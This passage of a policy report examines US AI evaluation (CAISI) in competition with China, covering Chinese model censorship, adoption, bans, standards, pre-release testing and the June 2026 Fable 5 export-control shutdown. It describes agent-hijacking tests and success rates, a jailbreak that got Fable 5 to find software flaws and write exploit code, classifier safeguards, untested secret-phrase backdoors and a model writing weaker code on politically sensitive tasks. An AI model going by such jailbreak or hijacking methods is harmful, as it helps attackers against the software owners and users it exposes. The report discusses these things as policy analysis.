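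Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025), however, reports answers that clearly contradicted official Chinese positions on several sensitive topics. Both results can be right, because answers vary with the question's wording, its language and the model version. The percentage of answers that follow official positions across many questions is better evidence than a single striking answer in either direction.

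These habits can survive in products sold under another company's name. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and the United States, describes a Swedish-funded study of models from ten companies, including new models built on Chinese ones. Retraining reduced the restrictions, but none of the ten was completely free of them. The restrictions matter more in a history tutor for schoolchildren, which will have to discuss Taiwan, than in a program that sorts invoices, which rarely will.

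Politics may also affect security. A study by the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek wrote less secure code when a task touched on topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, according to underreportedchina's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. This finding does not show that anyone intended the effect, but a buyer would want to know about it either way.

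CAISI's mandate includes searching for deliberate backdoors, but the findings it has highlighted about DeepSeek do not include one. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 did not test for backdoors. Ordinary benchmarks would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase, so this risk of dependence remains largely unmeasured.

### How widely people use Chinese models

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Chinese models quickly gained a large foreign audience. RAND (2026), an American research institute, found that visits to Chinese models' websites rose by 460% in two months, and that their share of the world market rose from 3% to 13%. Their share passed 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11. The gains were largest in developing countries and in countries with close political and economic ties to China. Traffic to American models kept growing over the same period.

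Website visits leave out people who run a downloaded model on their own machines. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but still judged that DeepSeek was behind American developers in adoption. DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. According to Ticong, that was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month.

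The most capable Chinese model is not always the most popular. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but that its first-month downloads were only 10% of R1's and less than 5% of gpt-oss's. The American model, gpt-oss, therefore had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. An American company can evidently compete for these users when it gives a model away.

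All these figures are from 2025, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 existed. They are also a poor measure of how much anyone depends on a model, because a student who tries one for an afternoon and a bank that builds its customer service on one may each account for a single download.

### Purchases and bans

CAISI's tests are most likely to affect a purchase through its agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) to support evaluation for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and buy AI tools. CAISI selects and interprets benchmarks and does hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. GSA says the aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. None of the three announcements names a model that an agency bought or rejected because of a test, so it is unclear from them whether the tests have affected any purchase.

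Bans on Chinese models have changed what agencies may buy, but most came too early for CAISI's published findings to have caused them. Around January 30, 2025, the House of Representatives told its staff not to install DeepSeek, and NASA prohibited it the next day, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Texas also acted early, and Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reported that New York and Virginia followed on February 10 and 11. CAISI did not publish its evaluation until September 30, and its earlier results on R1 were still internal to the Commerce Department when the governors acted.

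By July 2025 the Czech Republic had banned DeepSeek from government use, and Australia, South Korea, Italy, Taiwan and the Netherlands had issued bans or warnings, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank.

The widest American ban on DeepSeek came after CAISI's evaluation. On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order, which became public only in October, also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the department used a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, and that agencies could ask for exceptions within 60 days.

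The department's main reasons were that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the intelligence services wide access to private companies, and that DeepSeek collects personal information. It also said that the models might contain malware and that DeepSeek's iPhone app had critical vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny lists DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security company's analysis of the app among the order's sources. It does not list CAISI, but the list may be incomplete.

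Most of these reasons would hold whatever CAISI had found, because they concern DeepSeek's app and online service. CAISI tests downloaded models on its own machines, so no data goes to China. Its evidence would have been most useful for the part of the order about other companies' products. If an American contractor runs DeepSeek's model in Virginia, the model's weakness to hijacking still matters, wherever DeepSeek's servers are.

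The order names DeepSeek and its affiliates but not the developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two models that were strong at hacking in both governments' tests. The Pentagon's restrictions are wider. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Pentagon has been barred since June 30, 2026, from signing contracts with firms on its list of Chinese military companies, and from June 30, 2027, the rule also covers goods and services that include those firms' products. The Pentagon lists companies for their ties to the Chinese military, regardless of how their models perform in tests.

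Udinmwen (2026) noted in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the ban may be difficult to enforce, since an agency can buy software without knowing which model is inside it, and that it does not cover private computers or personal use. Experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected some private companies to follow the government anyway. That seems plausible for software firms that want federal contracts, because keeping a separate version for the government costs money. Chan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching" national security.

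The evidence that CAISI's security findings have changed what anyone bought is weak. The findings may have strengthened a case that officials had already accepted. They could matter more for choices among models that no government has banned, where a buyer can't decide based on server location.

### How a test becomes a standard

A testing office can also affect sales by helping to set technical standards. It might start with a method, such as CAISI's simulated office for testing agent hijacking. A standard based on that method must describe it precisely enough for two laboratories to test the same model and get the same result. It must specify what counts as a hijacking, how many attacks to try, and whether an agent fails if it starts the attacker's task but does not finish it.

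Someone then proposes the written method to a standards body. Many international AI standards come from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies. Experts from member countries draft the text, the members comment, and each country has one vote. The published standard is voluntary, but a hospital can write it into a contract and a government can write it into law. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a country that took no part in the drafting may end up applying the text.

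Wong and Fedasiuk argue that countries that set standards help their companies keep an advantage in global markets. Companies that already build to a standard have a head start.

The content of a test can also favor one side. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that grades models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. If a country importing AI required a good score on that benchmark, American companies would have to retrain their models on Beijing's positions or lose the market. By contrast, a strict limit on hijacking in 2025 would have excluded DeepSeek's models and admitted most American ones.

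Security tests are hard to turn into standards, however. A standard stays fixed for years so that everyone can follow it, while NIST found that a hijacking test has to change with each new model. GLM-5.2 would have passed a standard that listed the 31 public attacks, even though new attacks could still succeed. A better standard would describe a procedure, such as how much effort testers must put into inventing new attacks. But laboratories with more skillful testers would then fail more products, and a standard should remove that inconsistency.

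### Chinese and American standards work

A Chinese vice minister of industry said in August 2026 that the country had written nearly 200 key standards for AI (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). In November, China's market regulator said the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides these into 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 for particular industries, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

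These are the Chinese government's own counts, and Xinhua is its news agency. They don't show how many international AI standards exist, how many of the 78 anyone uses, or how much the other countries involved changed the Chinese drafts. A standard for smart water systems could help a Chinese company that sells them in Africa, but it would barely affect OpenAI's sales. The foundational standards on security and trustworthiness are closer to CAISI's work and probably matter more to American model developers.

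NIST lists a newer effort by CAISI, an initiative on standards for AI agents, which is meant to make agents secure enough for people to trust and able to work with one another. The second goal is a common reason to set a standard. For a traveler's agent from one company to book a seat through an airline's agent from another, both must use the same format for requests, payments and proof of identity. An early American format could become the one everyone builds on.

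The United States also works through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, a group of testing institutes that first met in San Francisco in 2024 under a different name. China was not a founding member. According to NIST, the network has published key practices for measuring AI systems and a list of open questions. These practices are not standards, but institutes that already test the same way will find it easier to agree when a draft standard comes to a vote.

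The third American effort is Trump's program to export American AI to allies and partners as a package, which the White House describes as running "from chips to models to standards". Including standards makes commercial sense, because a ministry that buys chips and models and adopts security rules that fit them will find it expensive to replace any one of the three. In its description, the White House names no buyers and gives no sales figures, so the program cannot yet be compared with China's numbers, which do not measure sales either.

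### Whether trust sells

Supporters of CAISI argue that credible tests help American companies sell their products. Critics usually reply that customers choose products based on price and openness. Each side is right in some cases, as the following hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle 100,000 emails a month. An American model costs 20 cents per email and a Chinese one costs 2 cents, so the American model costs $18,000 more each month. Two of the emails contain a hijacking attack. If 37% of attacks succeed against the Chinese model and 4% against the American one, as they did against R1 and the American models in the test with login codes, the Chinese model will be hijacked 0.66 more times a month on average. The American model is worth the extra money if a hijacking costs the company more than about $27,000. That would probably be true for a bank but not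 for a small bookshop.

The bank could not do this calculation without a test, so testing can help sell American AI to customers with a lot to lose. But the advantage shrinks as Chinese models improve. If only 8% of attacks on the Chinese model succeeded, a hijacking would have to cost $225,000 before the American model was worth the money. GLM-5.2's results suggest that Chinese developers are making their models harder to hijack, and an honest evaluator has to report such improvements.

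The adoption figures mostly support the people who stress price and openness, as does the House committees' account of why American firms use Chinese models. DeepSeek's downloads grew in 2025 even as governments were banning it, and Chinese models gained the most ground in developing countries, where $18,000 a month is harder to afford. The success of gpt-oss, an American model that people could download for free, also supports this view. The evidence is not decisive, because nobody has compared sales before and after a CAISI report, and the customers counted in download figures are the least likely to be banks.

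A buyer may also trust a security test but distrust the country that sells the product. In CAISI's announcement of its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American AI is also foreign to a ministry in Brazil, which may remember the White House's brief ban on two Anthropic models. No security score can reassure a buyer who is worried about losing access, but a copy of GLM-5.2 on the ministry's own machines will keep running whatever the American or Chinese government decides.

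Chinese export restrictions could weaken that advantage for future models. In October 2026 China proposed limits on the export of certain advanced AI models, according to Chan. If the limits cover the parameters of its best models, foreign customers can keep the old versions but will have to look elsewhere for new ones.

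## Testing American models before release

CAISI tests some American models before release, which could slow American companies down, unlike its tests of Chinese models. Opponents of a public evaluator object to the potential delay. Supporters reply that the tests protect the American lead by catching problems that would otherwise help an attacker or a competitor.

### How a pre-release test works

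CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers. It announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

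A thorough test needs two versions of the model. Testers use a version with reduced safeguards, or none, to measure what the model can do, because a model that refuses to write an attack would score zero on a hacking test it could otherwise pass. Testers then try to get past the safeguards on the version the company plans to sell. They need both results because the right response depends on how dangerous the model's abilities are and how well its safeguards work.

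Some tests also need specialists from other agencies. If a model answers a question about nuclear weapons, for example, only someone with the right clearance may be able to say whether the answer is correct. CAISI therefore convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who give feedback on the tests. When the testers find a problem, they tell the developer, who decides what to do.

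Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a second route for testing models before release, run mainly by security agencies. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. These partners might be banks or utilities that want to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

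According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft that Trump refused to sign in May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the list of officials to consult.

Outsiders know little about how the new route works in practice. The agencies met their August 1 deadline for designing it, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Days after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable,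 the US Government Restricts it*). CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 about a month later, so the instruction either did not last or did not apply to Chinese models.

CAISI does not seem to have published how long its pre-release tests usually take. The 30 days in the order are a maximum for one program, not a typical figure. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which were already on the market, took one to about three weeks.

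### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that defend important software.

Fable 5's safeguards relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block answers that look like help with an attack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a trick that got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. The company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

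In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private organizations also tried to break the safeguards. They and Anthropic's teams spent thousands of hours on this testing, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

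At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

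This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advised businesses to look for internal tools that sent requests to the two models, including tools that switched to Anthropic's latest model automatically and so could have been using Fable 5 without the company knowing.

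The letter gave no details of the government's concern, which turned out to be about a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the directive denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already offered them. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

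On June 16, four days into the shutdown, Z.ai released the parameters of GLM-5.2. That week, a programmer in Jakarta could download the best open Chinese model while Anthropic's best model was unavailable. But the programmer could still buy access to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which were both ahead of GLM-5.2 in CAISI's results, so Chinese developers still did not have the best product on the market.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations on June 26. The Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

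### What part the evaluations played

Amazon, not the government, ran the evaluation that set off the shutdown. Government testers had examined the safeguards before the launch, but their work apparently had little influence on the ban. Without CAISI, officials could still have read Amazon's report and acted on it under export control law. The case is therefore poor evidence that a testing office slows American developers down.

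Whether CAISI helped end the shutdown is harder to establish. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not seem to have published a statement, so the only direct account comes from Anthropic, which the result favored. The timing fits a test that reassured officials, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Anthropic had fixed the problem they complained about. Anthropic's wording also covers the old safeguards, and if CAISI considered those extraordinarily strong, its findings were a reason not to impose the ban at all.

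With more testers before the launch, the government might have found Amazon's technique first, and Anthropic could have blocked it in advance. But someone would probably have found another jailbreak. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said it suspected that no developer could currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If a government bans a model over any narrow jailbreak, it will keep banning models no matter how many testers it employs.

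Extra capacity would probably have been more useful after the report arrived. Officials needed to know whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. An evaluator can check this by giving the same tasks to several other models, which should take days at most. Anthropic said on the evening of June 12 that it had already made such a comparison. Officials had good reason not to take the company's word, but a government office with people available that weekend could have repeated the comparison. The shutdown might then have lasted a few days instead of 18, if officials were willing to change their minds.

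There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find it?

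Based on Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A scale like this could have helped in June, but officials may hesitate to rely on one that the companies wrote for themselves. CAISI could reasonably help draft the scale, since its job already includes helping industry write voluntary standards.

### Lost sales and lost development time

The controls lasted 18 days. That is about 7% of the eight-month American lead that CAISI estimated in May, and about 15% of the four-month lead it later found in hacking.

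These percentages would measure the damage only if the shutdown had stopped Anthropic from developing new models for 18 days, which would probably have delayed the next model and the ones after it by 18 days. The shutdown mainly stopped sales. Customers could not use Fable 5, but Anthropic still had it and could keep training its successor. If the successor came out on the planned date, Chinese developers gained no ground in capability.

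Lost sales can slow development, because revenue pays for computing power. The directive also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the new models in their work, and other staff had to build the new classifier. Anthropic has not said how much development time it lost. It probably lost some, but much less than 18 days of the whole company's work.

The same distinction applies to routine testing. If the government reviews every American model for 30 days before release while the developer continues training the next one, each release comes 30 days later than it otherwise would, but the delay does not grow. An eight-month lead shrinks to seven months and stays there.

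Now suppose developers have to stop all work during each review. A company that used to need 60 days for each new model would need 90, so it would improve its models at two-thirds of its former speed. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the eight-month lead would be gone in two years.

The June order is much closer to the first case. It does not call for a pause in training or prevent developers from using the new model internally during the review. The delay may also be shorter than the review, because companies run their own final tests. If those take three weeks and the government tests at the same time, a 30-day review adds nine days and a two-week review adds none.

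However, the delay could grow if there are too few testers. If developers submit two models a month and the office can finish only one, six will be waiting after half a year. Companies would have to wait if the program were compulsory and had no time limit. In a voluntary program with a 30-day limit, they would release their models on time, but officials would know less about them because the tests would be unfinished.

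Cooperating with the government also takes engineers. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers and to supply computing power for government tests. It also promised wider early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The company made these promises voluntarily, perhaps because it preferred testing to the risk of another ban, or because it wanted to repair its relations with the administration.

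### Misuse, theft and distillation

Supporters of testing would accept a short delay to avoid a larger loss. In the competition with China, that loss would likely come from someone misusing an American model against American targets, spies stealing the model, or Chinese developers copying its abilities through distillation.

The evidence that testing helps is strongest for misuse. Testers find a way past the safeguards, the developer blocks it, and attackers have to look for another. This happened with Fable 5, although Amazon found the problem and the fix came after release. If a government tester finds a similar problem before release, the developer can fix it without a shutdown.

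Good safeguards on American models give defenders a few extra months. This protection lasts only until a Chinese open-weight model with similar abilities comes out, because attackers can remove that model's safeguards.

Pre-release tests do much less against theft. Testing whether a model will write an attack does not show whether a spy could copy its parameters. That would require inspecting the company's networks and checking who has access to them, and NIST's description of the agreements does not mention such inspections. A capability test can at least show which models most need guarding. There is no documented case of a government test preventing the theft of a model.

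Testing can make theft slightly easier, since it gives more people access to the model. To limit this risk, the June order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk whenever the government gets access. The danger is small if testers only send requests to the company's servers, because they never receive the model's parameters.

The risk of a leak would be larger under the Secure A.I. Development Act, a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Developers would have to give the NSA a frontier model's parameters at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). One agency would then hold copies of all the leading American models. The NSA is probably better at keeping secrets than most companies, but in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts traced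 to the agency.

There is more public evidence of distillation, including the American security agencies' joint accusation against six Chinese developers. The White House science adviser's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 is harder to reconcile with the dates. Customers could use Fable 5 for about three days before the shutdown, and for another 15 between its return on July 1 and the release of Kimi K3 on July 16. Unless Moonshot had another way to access the model, it must have collected the answers and trained on them within those periods. This is possible because a developer can train a nearly finished model on new answers fairly quickly, but Kimi K3 probably got most of its basic abilities elsewhere.

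A pre-release test cannot stop distillation, which begins only when customers get access. Distillation would also be hard to catch with safeguards against hacking, because someone copying a model's programming skills can ask thousands of ordinary programming questions. Developers have to look for suspicious accounts instead. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and the same records might help it notice a customer collecting answers in bulk.

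The shutdown blocked distillation more effectively than any test could, but it also cut off paying customers, because nobody could get answers from Fable 5 while it was off.

### Voluntary and mandatory review

A mandatory program would treat American developers alike, while a voluntary one can hold back only those that cooperate. Anthropic supports compulsory rules. Even in its response to the ban, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

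Members of Congress have proposed several ways to test models before release. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the Energy Department test powerful models before they could go on sale. It would apply to developers whose systems exceeded a set amount of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill to put CAISI into law, proposed the *FRONTIER Act*, which would create federal oversight of how companies develop and release frontier models.

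Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would set up a risk board inside NIST and fine companies at least $100,000 for each day an unregistered model stayed available. A July draft of a Warner bill, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), defines a frontier model as any model that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could modify to do so. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would miss a model that reached the same ability with less computing. Because the draft defines models by ability, the government cannot know which ones the law covers until someone has tested them.

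Senate negotiators went further in September, when they considered a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

That same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz objected. A single objection defeats such a request, so the episode does not show how a majority of senators would have voted.

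Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, and report security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, doubted that companies preparing for enormous stock market listings would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

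Cruz objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and he thought Congress should not legislate hastily or without both parties. He described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China.

The table shows how much of the American lead each proposed review could use up, with the Fable 5 shutdown for comparison. The percentages are upper limits because they include the full length of each review as a delay to release.

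| Review or shutdown | Days | Share of an 8-month lead | Share of a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What some in industry wanted in May 2026 | 14 | 6% | 11% |
| Fable 5 shutdown | 18 | 7% | 15% |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | 21 | 9% | 17% |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | 30 | 12% | 25% |
| Bill that Cruz blocked | 45 | 18% | 37% |
| May draft of the order (voluntary) | 90 | 37% | 74% |

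Cruz's point about China is therefore stronger against a 45-day review than a 14-day one, and stronger in hacking, where CAISI measured an American lead of only four months. Even then, if developers could keep working during the review, it would shorten the lead by its own length only once, not with every new model.

A compulsory review might also constrain American companies more than Chinese ones. The Secure A.I. Development Act covers models in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese model sold in the United States. But a Chinese developer such as Z.ai could publish its model's parameters on a foreign website and ignore the fines. Chinese developers do, however, need their own government's approval to offer public AI services in China.

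The Fable 5 case gives some support to Cruz's worry about the Commerce Department, which imposed the ban without explaining it to the company. It also supports Warner's argument for a law, because the department imposed the ban under a system that was supposed to be voluntary. American developers can already face a compulsory shutdown, with no published standard for what triggers one and no deadline for ending it.

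Some Republicans accept that testing should be mandatory. The day Cruz objected, Hawley wrote in the Washington Post that frontier models should have to go through government testing before release, for national security reasons. Cruz said he was still working with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic AI risks. Warner said he would keep pushing his own bill, but he did not expect Congress to return until after the November 3 elections.

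## Does evaluation divert money, people and attention?

Even a test that delays no release uses money, computing power and staff time. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of those resources. Evaluation diverts resources from the competition with China if that alternative would have done more for American leadership than the tests do.

CAISI's budget alone doesn't show how much it diverts from American model development, because that depends on what its staff would otherwise be doing. Hiring a security engineer who would have trained models at OpenAI takes something away from model development, but hiring one at the same salary who would have tested a bank's website takes only from the bank.

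### Money

For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI research at NIST and allowed up to $10 million of that to go to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so IFP estimates its working budget at about $15 million.

The administration requested $27 million for the center in 2027, an increase of $16 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million, apparently because it counts an inflation adjustment as part of the increase.

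The table compares the 2026 appropriation and the 2027 request with larger sums. The company figure is the average for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, based on the $650 billion that Brookings reported they planned to spend in 2026. The research figure comes from Kovac (2026), *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The figure for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

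| Compared with | Amount | CAISI at $10 million | CAISI at $27 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large company's planned spending, 2026 | $162.5 billion | 0.006% | 0.02% |
| Federal pledge for AI in research, July 2026 | $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| NIST's whole budget, 2026 | $1.85 billion | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| BIS in the Senate's 2027 bill | $414 million | 2.4% | 6.5% |

If the $5 billion pledge covers five years instead of one, CAISI's share rises to 1% at its present budget of $10 million. On average, each of the four companies spends that much in about half an hour.

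If the center closed, its money would go to another government program or stay in the Treasury. It would not go into a new model, because Congress doesn't pay to train ChatGPT. The fair comparison is therefore between the center and other things the government could do about China.

The best example of such a trade-off is NIST's budget request, in which AI was the only program the administration wanted to expand. The administration proposed cutting quantum research by $29.5 million, or 32%, and biotechnology by $20.4 million, or 35%. NIST lists both fields, along with AI, among the technologies in which the United States is competing for global leadership. Canceling CAISI's increase would have freed enough money to reverse slightly more than half of the quantum cut, so someone who thinks quantum computers will matter more than AI tests has a reasonable objection. But the proposed cuts to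 NIST's research programs totaled $145 million, nine times CAISI's increase, and most of them would have been proposed even without that increase.

The money could also go to enforcing export controls. Rhodium Group's estimates suggest that strict enforcement could double the American advantage in computing power in 2027. If BIS is missing smugglers because it has too few investigators, $10 million might do more there than at CAISI. But it would raise the bureau's budget by only 2.4%, and the dispute in Washington over enforcement is mostly about what officials want to enforce.

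### People

NIST's 2026 budget lists 93 positions for all its AI work and does not list CAISI's separately. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing, so CAISI probably employs a few dozen people at most.

The 2027 request would add 34 positions across the center. Nine are for AI research scientists and research engineers, the staff most likely to build models if they worked elsewhere. The others include five evaluation scientists, two specialists in offensive hacking, a standards architect and three administrators. If all nine researchers would otherwise have joined the leading AI companies, those companies would have nine fewer people out of many thousands.

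Some of the nine probably wouldn't have gone to those companies. NIST planned to pay its new technical staff $143,913 or $169,279, and the ordinary federal scale in Washington stops at about $195,200. IFP thinks the center has to use special hiring powers to pay above that limit if it is to compete with industry for senior researchers. Someone who accepts $169,279 has often turned down a much larger offer, and might otherwise work for a university or a nonprofit. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites outside experts to serve as guest researchers, who can return to their old jobs afterward.

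A more plausible worry is that CAISI competes with companies for people who are good at testing models. If an experienced tester leaves Google for the government, Google may take longer to check its next model. This is unlikely to delay American AI much, because the center is hiring at most a few dozen people, but it could matter in a narrow field. Perhaps only a few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory.

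So far, the government has had more trouble keeping these people than finding them. In February 2025, Fortune reported a plan to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, including staff of what was then the AI Safety Institute. Lawfare argued that such losses could weaken the American lead, because NIST's experts had helped build it. In April 2026, a new director of the center lost the job within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

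Three senior people are a large loss for an office of this size. The bill to put the center into law would also cap how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it because he did not yet know the right number.

### Computing power

Running a test takes far less computing than training a model. Five attempts at each of UK AISI's 70 short hacking tasks make 350 attempts. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per attempt on tasks it reliably solved, and at that price all 350 would cost about $4,400. Hard tasks cost more because a model that gets stuck may keep working for hours, but even at 20 times the price the total would be less than $90,000.

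A testing office needs computing power to run many models, each in several setups. For a well-funded CAISI with an $84 million budget, IFP sets aside about $5.7 million a year for computing, equal to 8% of staff and overhead costs. One of the four big companies spends that much in less than 20 minutes.

Companies also contribute computing power, as Anthropic promised to do after the Fable 5 shutdown. Chips used for government tests can't serve customers or train the next model at the same time. This would matter if chips were very scarce in the week before a launch, but the tests involve only a few thousand conversations with a model that will soon have millions of users.

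### Attention

The cost of the staff time companies spend on testing is harder to estimate. Testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch took thousands of hours in total. Even 10,000 hours would equal a year's work for five full-time employees, at about 2,000 hours each. Anthropic would also have done much of this testing without the government, because a company that sells a model good at hacking has its own reasons to check whether criminals can use it.

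Treating every staff hour as average understates the burden, however, because only a few people at a company know a new model's safeguards well, and they are in high demand in the weeks before a launch. If government testers need those people to explain the system or reproduce a finding, the company can't replace the lost hours by hiring. No company has published figures on how much of their time testing takes. A fixed contact and a standard way of giving testers access would help, and would do much less harm than dropping the tests.

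Officials have limited time too. After Fall resigned, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over the center while still running NIST, which has about 2,700 positions. Congress has held hearings and committee votes on the center's name, budget and legal status, and could have used that time for power lines or chip smuggling. The White House's science office, which has to follow every field of research, gets only $8 million a year, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

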